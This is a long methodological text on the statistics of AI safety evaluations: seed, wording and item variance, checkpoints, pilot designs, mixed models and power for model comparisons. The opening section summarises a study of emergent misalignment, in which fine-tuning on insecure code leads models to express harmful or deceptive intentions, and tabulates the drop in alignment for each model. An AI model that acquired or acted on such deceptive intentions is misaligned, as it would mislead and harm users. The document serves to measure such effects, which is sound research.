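*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used two seeds to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model express harmful or deceptive intentions on unrelated subjects. For each of 12 open models and each seed, they trained one version on insecure code and one on secure code. A judge scored 720 sentence completions from each version for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how far the insecure-code version scored below the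 secure-code version for the five models where this drop was statistically significant on at least one seed. Asterisks mark the significant drops.

| Model | First seed | Second seed | Change between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.66 |

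Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently and that three show it inconsistently. The verdict on those three changes with the seed, so a study with one seed would have reported either two affected models or five. The losses agree more than the verdicts do, since all ten (two for each of the five models) are positive. DeepSeek-V3.1 changes the most between seeds, but it counts as consistent because both its losses are far from zero.

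Counting how many seeds give significant results is a poor way to combine them. With one pair of models per seed, a significance test can use only the variation among completions, so it tests whether those two models differ, not whether the recipe causes the difference. Requiring significance on both seeds also makes real effects easy to miss. If each test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, two independent tests would both detect it only 64% of the time. Averaging the two losses and reporting the spread between them would use the same data better, though an estimate of that spread from two seeds is very imprecise.

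### Subtracting evaluation noise

Averages from different seeds would differ even if training had no random effect, because each model's score contains noise from its own evaluation. The observed variance between seed averages estimates the seed component plus this noise:

observed variance = seed + (item × seed + answers/K)/N

If all the models answered the same items, a researcher can estimate the noise from the same data:

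1. For each item and each model, average the K labels.
2. From each of these averages, subtract the item's mean over all models and the model's mean over all items, and add back the overall mean. The result is a residual, the part that neither the item nor the model explains alone.
3. Square the residuals, add them up and divide by (N − 1)(S − 1).
4. Divide by N and subtract the result from the observed variance of the model averages.

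In the running example, step 3 gives 0.01 + 0.0687/5 = 0.0237 on average. Dividing this by the 200 items gives a noise variance of 0.00012. The observed variance would average 0.00102, and subtracting the noise variance gives the seed component of 0.0009.

Here noise makes up only 12% of the observed variance. With 50 items and one answer to each, it would make up 64%, and a team that skipped the subtraction would estimate a seed standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 3. With three seeds, the subtraction would also give a negative number about 11% of the time in the larger design and 47% of the time in the smaller one. A negative result means that the evaluation was too noisy to measure the seed component, so it doesn't prove that seeds have no effect.

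Evaluating one trained model twice is a simpler check on the noise. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used it in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, a study of which mathematics problems are hard for a model. They trained a model with half a billion parameters from five seeds and labeled a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of its attempts. They measured the overlap between two sets of hard problems as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.751 between different seeds and 0.798 between two evaluations of the same trained model. Disagreement, which is one minus the overlap, was therefore 0.249 between seeds and 0.202 between evaluations, so re-evaluation alone reproduced about 81% of the apparent seed effect.

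Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found the opposite, with more variation from the training seed than from the choice of test items. They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times on the same data, with a different seed each time, and tested each version on 1,000 items with greedy decoding. The average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They compared this with a sampling error of ±3.4 points from the choice of items. That figure is probably the half-width of a 95% interval, since a percentage from 1,000 independent items has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. If so, the standard deviation between seeds was about two and a half times the standard error from the items.

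Evaluation noise can't explain much of that spread. All three models answered the same items, so the choice of items shifted their scores together. Even if two of the models had disagreed on a fifth of the items, the resulting noise would have had a standard deviation of only 1 point.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Chakma and colleagues labeled each problem as hard or not hard, and most of the disagreement came from problems near the 10% threshold, where one or two lucky attempts change the label. Kirouane and Petrocheilos averaged over 1,000 items, which cancels most of that luck but not the shift that a training seed applies to every item. An evaluator who lists the requests that defeat a model should therefore focus first on the number of answers per item, while one who reports a recipe's average rate should focus first on the number of trained models.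 The 81% is not a share of variance in a mean score, so it does not justify reducing a seed variance component.

The variance between training seeds also depends on what is being measured. The three Greek models differed by 7.7 points in accuracy, but all of them almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Part of the accuracy gap arose because the low-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A team can't assume that harmful compliance will vary between seeds by the same amount as accuracy or reasoning language.

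### How well a few seeds measure seed variance

If the averages of S trained models are normally distributed, then (S − 1) times their observed variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-square distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation between trained models. The table shows the interval's limits as multiples of the observed standard deviation, and in points when the observed standard deviation is 3 points.

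| Trained models | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if the observed value is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 | 1.3 to 96 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 | 1.6 to 19 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 2.3 to 4.4 |

Two seeds give almost no information about the size of the seed component, because the upper limit of the interval can exceed 50 points, the largest standard deviation a percentage can have. With three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points around their estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points. Adding test items reduces evaluation noise but doesn't otherwise narrow these intervals, because the degrees of freedom depend on the number of trained models.

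With only a few seeds, a team is more likely to underestimate the variation between seeds than to overestimate it. The observed standard deviation will be less than half the true one 38% of the time with two seeds, 22% with three and 9% with five. If a team trains two models and they score within a point of each other, that is only weak evidence that its recipe is stable.

The intervals also assume that results are normally distributed across training runs, which may not be true. Two of the three Greek models scored almost the same and the third scored far lower, which looks more like an occasional failed run than symmetric variation. If one run in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that none of three seeds will fail, and the team will then underestimate the variance by far more than the table suggests.

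Pooling several recipes gives a more precise estimate of seed variation if seeds cause about the same amount of variation in each recipe. A team averages the variances within recipes and adds up their degrees of freedom. Five recipes with three seeds each give ten degrees of freedom, so an observed standard deviation of 3 points has an interval of 2.1 to 5.3 points. Chang and colleagues had only two fine-tuning seeds per base model, but their 75 base models give 75 degrees of freedom. The true standard deviation is then within about 20% of the observed one, as long as every base model is equally sensitive to its fine-tuning seed.

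### What neighbouring checkpoints can stand in for

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Checkpoints require no extra training, so a team might hope to use the last few from one run instead of training with several seeds.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten that differed only in initialisation and ten that differed only in data order. On benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, they compared the variation between these runs with the variation among the last checkpoints of a single run. Across benchmarks, checkpoint variation was strongly correlated with variation from initialisation (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86).

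This supports using checkpoints to choose between benchmarks, because a benchmark that fluctuates a lot near the end of training probably also varies a lot between seeds. But it doesn't give the size of the seed component, because the R² would be 1 even if seed variation were three times checkpoint variation on every benchmark. The experiment also included no safety tests.

Checkpoints from one run can't show whether the whole run came out unusually safe or unsafe, because they share an initialisation and nearly all of their training. Suppose that the example's seed component of 0.0009 is made up of 0.0003 that fluctuates independently between checkpoints and 0.0006 that is common to the whole run. Averaging five checkpoints would lower the component to 0.00066, while averaging two separately trained models would lower it to 0.00045. If the team treated the five checkpoints as five seeds,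 it would calculate a training standard error of 0.8 points from their spread, when the true figure is 2.6.

Averaging over checkpoints is still worthwhile when the question is about a training recipe. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two pretraining datasets would give the better large model. Averaging the final checkpoints of both small and large models raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% for the mean of 30 benchmarks. For a claim about one released model, the evaluator should test the released checkpoint, because nobody will use the neighbouring checkpoints.

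Measuring variation between checkpoints also takes many checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 were enough to estimate the standard deviation of checkpoint scores to within 20% on most benchmarks. But they drew those 20 from the same 30 checkpoints they used to calculate the true value, which makes the estimate look more accurate than it is. If checkpoint scores were independent and normally distributed, an estimate from 20 checkpoints would fall within 20% of the true standard deviation about 78% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 50 checkpoints.

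During fine-tuning, neighbouring checkpoints can also differ because the behaviour is still changing. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, one DeepSeek-V3.1 run showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 of 40 and then deteriorated sharply. The spread among its checkpoints would mostly reflect this trend and could overstate the variation between finished models. The timing of the change also depends on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so stopping at step 24, which looked safe in the first run, would have been too late in the second.

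## Estimating the components from a pilot run

So far we have assumed that the team knows its variance components. In practice it has to estimate them, usually from a pilot, a small run completed before the team settles the design of the main experiment. The pilot has to vary every factor of interest, in combinations that let the team separate their effects.

### Designing the pilot

Every factor needs at least two levels. The table gives five possible layouts for the running example.

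| Layout | What the team can't separate or see |
|---|---|
| One model, one wording, 5 answers per item | Item, item by wording and item by seed merge. Wording and seed are invisible. |
| One model, 3 wordings, each item in only one of them, 5 answers | Item merges with both its interactions. Seed is invisible. |
| One model, every item in 3 wordings, 1 answer each | Item by wording merges with answer sampling, and item with item by seed. Seed is invisible. |
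| 3 models, each tested in a different wording | Wording merges with seed, and item by wording with item by seed. |
| 3 models, 3 wordings, every item in all nine combinations, 2 answers each | All six components are separate. |

With 30 items, the last layout takes 540 answers and three training runs. It needs the second answer because a single 0-or-1 result can't distinguish a model's particular weakness on an item from chance, as *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains.

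The repeated answers must also be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine language-model judges score the output of 42 systems three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned byte-identical responses because the service relaying them had cached the earlier ones. Analyzing those data would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. Some judges also returned empty responses because their token limit was too low, so they dropped out of the panel without an error message. A team should log an identifier for each response and count the empty ones before estimating anything.

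Messing recommends at least 30 items, 2 wordings and 3 repeats (180 calls) to find the largest component, and at least 30 items, 3 wordings and 5 repeats (450 calls) for usable estimates. He also recommends adding a second judge on part of the data to get intervals close to their nominal coverage.

### Mean squares

Analysis of variance compares how much averages differ with how much noise alone would make them differ. Suppose the team tests one model on four items in three wordings, with ten answers per combination. Each cell gives the share of those ten answers that were harmful.

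| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording mean | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.2 |

With N = 4 items, V = 3 wordings and K = 10 answers per cell, the team calculates three mean squares:

- Items: V × Σ(item mean − overall mean)² / (N − 1) = 0.14
- Wordings: N × Σ(wording mean − overall mean)² / (V − 1) = 0.0025
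- Interaction: Σ(cell − item mean − wording mean + overall mean)² / [(N − 1)(V − 1)] = 0.01583

The answer variance, with the correction for small K, is 0.12963. The expected mean square for the interaction is the item × wording component plus the answer variance divided by K. The expected mean square for items is that same sum plus V times the item component, and for wordings it is that sum plus N times the wording component. Setting each mean square equal to its expected value and solving for the components gives the estimates.

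| Component | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Item by wording | 0.01583 − 0.12963/10 | 0.00287 |
| Item | (0.14 − 0.01583)/3 | 0.04139 |
| Wording | (0.0025 − 0.01583)/4 | −0.00333 |

The wording estimate is negative because the three wording means happened to be closer together than expected from noise alone. As with training seeds, this doesn't mean that the true component is zero. With only three wordings, a one-sided 95% upper limit for the standard deviation between wordings is about 9 points.

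Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, does this before calculating its summary coefficients. Zero is acceptable in a report that explains the replacement, but dangerous in a plan, because a team that enters zero for the wording component will conclude that one wording is enough.

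A team can compute mean squares in a spreadsheet without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. But the formulas require a complete table with equal numbers of answers, and a single truncated batch or a judge that returns no score can leave gaps in it.

### Restricted maximum likelihood

A linear mixed model handles incomplete tables. For the team's full pilot, it uses the same sum of effects as the running example:

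label = overall mean + item + wording + seed + item × wording + item × seed + remainder

The model also assumes that the effects and the remainder follow normal distributions. Messing fits models of this kind with the lme4 package for the programming language R. The team's version would be

`lmer(label ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|wording) + (1|seed) + (1|item:wording) + (1|item:seed))`

The input is a file with one row per answer, and the output is the overall mean and six variances. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the variances that make the observed differences most probable, after accounting for the information used to estimate the mean. On a complete, balanced table, it gives the same variance estimates as the mean-squares method, as long as none of the mean-squares estimates is negative.

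When mean squares would give a negative variance estimate, REML gives an estimate of exactly zero and the software reports a "singular fit". Messing notes that this happens routinely when the true variance is small. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the usual chi-square distribution is the wrong reference for testing whether a variance is zero. For a single component, it makes the p-value twice as large as it should be.

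The labels are 0 or 1, so a model with one remainder variance for all items can't be exactly right. An item with a 50% chance of compliance has an answer variance of 0.25, and an item with a 1% chance has 0.0099. In a balanced pilot the estimated components are still valid averages, but the software's intervals may be wrong. Messing considers the linear model adequate for rates between 30% and 70% and recommends checking it against a logistic model at more extreme rates, such as the team's 20%.

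### A logistic mixed model

A logistic mixed model applies the same sum to the log-odds of a harmful answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + item + wording + seed + item × wording + item × seed

Each label is then 1 with probability p. There is no remainder because p fixes the answer variance at p(1 − p). No combination of effects can make p less than 0 or greater than 1.

Keller and colleagues used models of this kind to get their narrower intervals. The fit also estimates the difficulty of each question. NIST reports that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' answers. NIST suggests that such estimates can reveal faulty questions. In a safety test, they could identify requests with unusually high or low compliance rates.

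The drawback is that this approach assumes log-odds follow a normal distribution across items. If a model refuses every time on half of the requests, the log-odds for those requests are extremely low, and the data can't determine how low. The estimated item variance then depends on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail.

### From log-odds to percentage points

Variance components on the log-odds scale can't go into the formulas for the standard error of a rate. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but 5% only to 13% and 1% only to 3%. The same wording effect therefore changes the probability a lot for borderline requests and very little for requests the model nearly always refuses.

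Shares of variance also change with the scale. In the April 2026 version of his paper, Messing found that the interaction between item and judge made up 44% of the variance of a single safety label in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one. Both figures came from the same labels, 94% of which were "safe". He warns against applying such shares to tests with other base rates.

Simulation converts the components:

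1. Draw several hundred items, wordings and seeds from the fitted normal distributions, and draw an interaction effect for every pair that needs one.
2. Add the effects to the constant for every combination and convert each sum to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)).
3. Average p over items and seeds for each wording. The variance of these averages is the wording component on the probability scale. Do the same for items and for seeds.
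4. For each interaction, average p over the remaining factor, subtract the two main effects and the overall mean, and take the variance of what is left.
5. Average p(1 − p) over all combinations to get the answer variance.

An interaction can appear in step 4 even if the logistic model has none, because a wording that adds the same amount to every item's log-odds still moves borderline items by more percentage points than items near 0% or 100%.

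A small shift in log-odds moves the average rate by the shift times the average of p(1 − p) over items, which is the answer variance of 0.0687. If the logistic model gives a standard deviation of 0.29 between wordings, the standard deviation in the average rate is 0.29 × 0.0687, or 2.0 percentage points. Using p(1 − p) at the team's overall rate of 20% would instead give 0.29 × 0.16, or 4.6 points. That is too high because it treats every request as if it had a 20% chance of success, when many have almost none.

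### Bayesian hierarchical models

Unlike REML, which returns a single value for each variance, a Bayesian model returns a range. Before seeing the data, the researcher states a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values, and the software combines it with the data into a posterior distribution. When the data contain little information about a component, its posterior should be wide.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes this approach for AI evaluations. Its models nest questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. They use partial pooling, which moves estimates for groups with little data towards the average of similar groups. The institute's software, also called *HiBayES*, applies such models to logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

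Luettgau and colleagues say that the method gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, but their demonstrations don't test this. One uses 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Another uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten attempts per task but 11,650 observations altogether. They don't check estimates from small samples against a known answer in either case.

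On most tasks in the GAIA analysis, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, predicted the data better than an otherwise identical binomial model. A beta distribution can put most of its mass near 0 and 1, so it suits safety tests in which most requests always fail and a few always succeed.

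With small samples, the priors can determine the result. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal distribution with scale 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which puts 95% probability on values below 0.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of about 1.8 in log-odds. The prior barely moved these estimates because they were based on thousands of questions. If the model had instead answered 9 of 20 coding questions and 17 of 20 reasoning questions correctly, a rough calculation with the same prior puts the two estimates only about 2 points apart, so the result would look stable even though the observed rates differ by 40 points.

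The same prior would be a poor choice for the team's wordings, because it gives a probability of only 0.4% to a standard deviation of 0.29 or more, the value in the conversion example. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating priors explicitly lets other researchers criticise them, and recommend simulating data from the prior to check that it is reasonable. A team planning an experiment should also refit the model with a much wider prior. If the recommended design changes, the pilot doesn't contain enough information to choose a design.

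Their rule for showing that two models perform equally well is unsafe with small samples. Two models count as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. Collecting less data on one model widens its interval, which makes this result more likely.

### Resampling each level

A bootstrap shows how uncertain the estimated components are. In a crossed pilot, the team separately resamples items, wordings and seeds with replacement, keeps all the answers for the combinations drawn, and estimates the components again. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the estimates for each component forms an interval. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses 2,000 rounds. It resamples whole cells, each a pairing of one language model with one prompt, because the cell is the only random effect in its statistical model.

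The bootstrap fails for factors with few levels. If the pilot used three wordings and the team draws three from them with replacement, all three draws are the same wording in 11% of rounds, and the variance between the drawn wordings is on average a third too small. No round can include a wording more extreme than those in the pilot.

A parametric bootstrap instead simulates new wordings from the fitted model. Messing reports that ordinary intervals based on about three wordings contain the true value 80% to 90% of the time instead of 95%, and that a parametric bootstrap restores the intended coverage. But if the fitted wording variance is zero, none of the simulated wordings has any effect, so the bootstrap can't show that the zero arose by chance.

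### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, developed in educational testing, is a two-step method for using a pilot to choose a design. A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D-study, then puts them into the error formula for designs that have not been run. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference for its formulas.

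For N items, V wordings, S trained models and K answers per combination, the team's formula is

Var(score) = item/N + wording/V + seed/S + item × wording/(N × V) + item × seed/(N × S) + answers/(N × V × S × K)

With 300 items, 3 wordings, 3 models and one answer per combination, the example's components give a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 4.3 for the original run. The team can compare hundreds of designs this way without collecting another answer.

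Which formula to use depends on the decision. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings of second-language learners, distinguishes absolute error from relative error. Absolute error includes everything that changes a score, so it applies when the team asks whether harmful compliance is below 5%. Relative error includes only what can change the ranking of whatever is being compared. If two models answer the same requests in the same wordings, a wording that raises both models' rates equally does not add to relative error.

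### How far to trust a pilot

Messing's April version reports that the projections identified the most effective single change to a design in 98% of simulations under his standard assumptions. When he broke those assumptions in five ways, such as using correlated effects or unusually similar wordings, the projected variance was off by at most 9%. On real data, a small pilot led to the same broad advice as a run 4.5 times as large.

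Such simulations test whether sampling error in the components changes the advice, but they can't show that the formula has the right terms. The April version left the judges' average strictness out of its projection for the AILuminate data and recommended doubling the items. Including that term, as Messing's later figures do, favors doubling the judges instead, which would cut the variance by about 36%, compared with about 20% for doubling the items.

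A pilot can also identify the largest variance component of a single label and still miss the component that matters most for the average. Messing reports that estimates of wording variance from three wordings have a bias below 4%. Low bias means that the errors cancel over many pilots, but the team will run only one. In the running example, his 450-call pilot would estimate the wording component at zero or less in 52% of runs, even though wording contributes 43% of the variance of the team's original score when the claim is about its one trained model.

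Estimating the variance between systems precisely requires many systems, just as estimating seed variance precisely requires many seeds. More judgments of the same systems don't make up for having few of them. Anand had 350,000 judgments but only 42 systems, and the bootstrap interval for the variance between systems exceeded 100% of the estimate. The interval was about ±7% for the smallest detectable difference between two systems, which depends on interactions estimated from far more data.

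A D-study that treats the estimates as exact can understate the standard error. Suppose the pilot estimate of the wording component is zero, and the team chooses one wording, 300 items and three models, with one answer from each model per item. The team would expect a standard error of 2.6 points, but the true value would be 3.2.

### Planning on a cautious value

A safer plan uses an upper limit for each component estimated from only a few levels. The team can set the limit so that the true value exceeds it only one time in five. If the level averages are roughly normally distributed, the multipliers below convert their observed standard deviation into that limit.

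| Levels in the pilot | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.2 |

The team squares the result and subtracts the noise variance, which for wordings is the interaction mean square divided by the number of items. For Messing's 450-call pilot, the cautious estimate of the standard deviation between wordings would typically be about 7.6 points, although the true value is 2. Spreading the same 450 calls over 25 items in nine wordings, with two answers per combination, would lower the estimate to about 4.8. A pilot should therefore use its calls to cover more levels of the factors that will have few levels in the main run, and take only two answers per combination.

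If the team plans with a cautiously high estimate of the variance between wordings, it can spread the answers it already planned over more wordings. A cautious estimate for training seeds requires more training runs. If the scores of three models trained with different seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, the cautious value is 6.4 before subtracting noise, and keeping the same standard error would take more than four times as many runs. Before committing to those runs, the team should pool seed variances from similar recipes, or train the models in batches and update the estimate after each batch.

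The cautious values are for choosing the design. Messing's quick-start guide also uses the pilot's components to compute the final interval, which carries the pilot's errors into the published result. If the main run has several levels of each factor, the team should re-estimate the components from the main run and base the published standard error on the new estimates.

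## Power for comparing two models or two training recipes

Many safety decisions depend on a comparison, such as whether a new model complies with more harmful requests than the old one, or whether a change to the training recipe lowers compliance. Once a team has estimated its variance components, it can calculate the smallest difference that a planned comparison could detect.

### False positives, power and the minimum detectable effect

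Suppose the team calls a difference significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the two true rates are equal, chance will produce a significant result 5% of the time, which is the false positive rate, α. If the true rates differ, the test will miss the difference with probability β. Power is the probability of detecting it, 1 − β.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a true difference of 1.96 standard errors gives 50% power, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the significance threshold as above it. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, since a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of the time. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors of the difference. For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24, and detecting the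 same difference requires about 34% more items than at 80% power.

### Pairing on the same items

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 200 requests once. A gives 45 harmful answers and B gives 30, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. If the team treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points and the result just misses significance (z = 1.93).

But 20 requests drew a harmful answer from both models, and most of the rest drew one from neither. These requests provide no evidence about which model is more compliant. A alone failed on 25 requests and B alone on 10. If the models were equally compliant, each of these 35 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, so z = (25 − 10)/√35 = 2.54, which is significant at the 5% level. This is McNemar's test, or the sign test applied to 0-or-1 scores.

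The general method is to subtract one model's score from the other's on every item and calculate the standard error from those differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both models tend to fail on the same requests, so pairing removes the variation they share. Miller calls this a free reduction in variance and recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores.

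In the running example, the between-item variance for one trained model in one wording is 0.09. We assume the between-item variance of the difference between two models is 0.03, which implies a correlation of 0.83 across items between their true rates. The table gives the minimum detectable effect for two particular trained models with 200 items in one wording.

| Answers per item from each model | Unpaired (points) | Paired (points) |
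|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 8.4 | 3.4 |

Without pairing, sampling more answers per item hardly improves precision, because most of the variance comes from differences between items. Pairing removes most of that variance, so the main remaining source of noise is randomness in the answers, which more answers per item can reduce. With five answers per item, pairing improves precision as much as using 3.6 times as many items.

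### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller derived a formula for the number of items a paired comparison needs. Let ω² be the between-item variance of the difference, σ_A² and σ_B² the two models' answer variances, and K_A and K_B the numbers of answers per item. With n independent items, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / n]

Let T be the smallest measured difference that counts as significant. If there is no true difference, T lies z_(α/2) standard errors above zero, so T = z_(α/2) × SE. If the true difference is δ and the test should miss it with probability β, T lies z_β standard errors below δ, so T = δ − z_β × SE. Setting the two expressions equal gives the minimum detectable effect:

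δ = (z_(α/2) + z_β) × SE

Substituting for SE and solving for n gives the sample size:

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

The required number of items grows with the inverse square of the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of items.

In Miller's first case, an evaluator reads the models' token probabilities, so the answer variances are zero. With ω² = 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes 2.80² × (1/9)/0.03², or 969 items. Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions.

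His second case has 198 items, the same ω² and an answer variance of 1/6 for each model. He reports that going from one answer per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The formula gives 13.3 and 7.6 for 198 items, and his figures match what it gives for 200. With unlimited answers per item, the minimum detectable effect would still be 6.6 points.

The value of ω² is also incorrect. Miller assumes that each model's item scores are uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and that their correlation is 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, not 1/9, which would require a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the first case needs 727 items, and the effects in the second are 12.9 and 6.8 points. The formula is correct, but the example shows how much the result depends on the correlation, which a team should estimate from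 a pilot.

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) adapts the formula to games between models, with eight shared opponents instead of questions as the items. Replaying games against the same opponents reduces chance variation but not the variation between opponents.

### Answer noise after pairing

How much repeated answers help depends on how much of the variance in the score difference comes from items and how much from answers. Wang measured both for every pair of similarly accurate models on many tests, using millions of scores on individual items. Once the scores were paired, answer noise was usually larger than item noise.

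On MATH500, the standard error from answers was about twice the standard error from items, close to the ratio of 2.1 in the running example. The ratio was about six when Wang compared two training runs started from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task in that comparison would cut the total standard error to about 0.24 of its value with one answer.

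Wang also calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference has to reach about 12 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 1.4 times the significance threshold.

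The total noise was easier to predict than its parts. With one answer per question, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. This is half the unpaired variance. Wang explains this with a statistical model in which two similar language models have the same chance u of success on any question, and u follows a beta distribution across questions with parameters p and 1 − p. The variance of the difference on one question is 2u(1 − u), which averages exactly p(1 − p). The running example fits this rule fairly well, with a variance of 0.167 compared with the predicted 0.16. Readers can use the rule to judge published results that don't report paired standard errors. For instance, on 500 questions at 50% accuracy, the minimum detectable effect is about 6.3 points.

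There are exceptions. Item noise was larger at low temperature on CRUXEval, except when the models reasoned step by step before answering. On tests where a model can guess the right answer, such as MMLU, the noise was closer to that of independent scores when accuracy was near chance. Other exceptions were one coding system that used a deterministic filter and some Llama models whose answers varied less than expected.

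All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so answer noise may not dominate in a safety test. Larsen found that most harmful requests drew the same label every time. Requests that both models always refuse add neither kind of noise, but requests that one model always refuses and the other always fulfils add only item noise. Two models with different safety training may differ in this way on many requests, in which case adding items would help more than sampling more answers per item.

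### Comparing two recipes

Miller's formula applies to two particular trained models. For a claim about recipes, the seed component enters once for each recipe, and the items can't average it away. If the team trains S models with each recipe and tests them all on the same N items in the same wording, with K answers per item, the variance of the difference is

Var(difference) = 2 × seed/S + (item × recipe + 2 × item × seed/S)/N + 2 × answers/(N × S × K)

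The item × recipe term covers requests on which the recipes themselves differ. In the example, the two models' item-by-seed interactions account for 0.02 of the 0.03 between-item variance, which leaves 0.01 for this term. The main effect of the wording cancels because both recipes are tested with the same wording. If a wording helped one recipe more than the other, that difference would not cancel, and the team would need to test several wordings to detect it.

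With one seed per recipe, 200 items and five answers per item, the variance is 0.0018 + 0.00015 + 0.00014, so the standard error is 4.6 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 13 points. The first term alone gives 2.80 × √0.0018, or about 12 points, and adding items cannot reduce the detectable effect below that.

A team that leaves out the seed term will believe that it can detect a difference of 4.7 points. Its threshold for significance would be 3.3 points, and two recipes with the same average rate would differ by more than that 47% of the time. With 2,000 items, this false positive rate would rise to about 80%, because adding items shrinks the threshold but not the variation between seeds.

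The next table shows designs that spread the answers over more models, with each model answering each of the 200 items once. The middle column applies if the team already knows the variance components. The last column applies if the team has to estimate the noise from the models in the comparison, using a t distribution with 2(S − 1) degrees of freedom.

| Trained models per recipe (S) | Detectable effect, known variance (points) | Detectable effect, t distribution (points) |
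|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | No estimate possible |
| 2 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Training five seeds per recipe and sampling one answer per item uses the same 2,000 answers as training one seed per recipe and sampling five, but lowers the detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7. With 8 degrees of freedom, the multiplier rises from 2.80 to 3.20, which raises the detectable effect to about 8 points. Whether the gain is worth eight more training runs depends on their cost.

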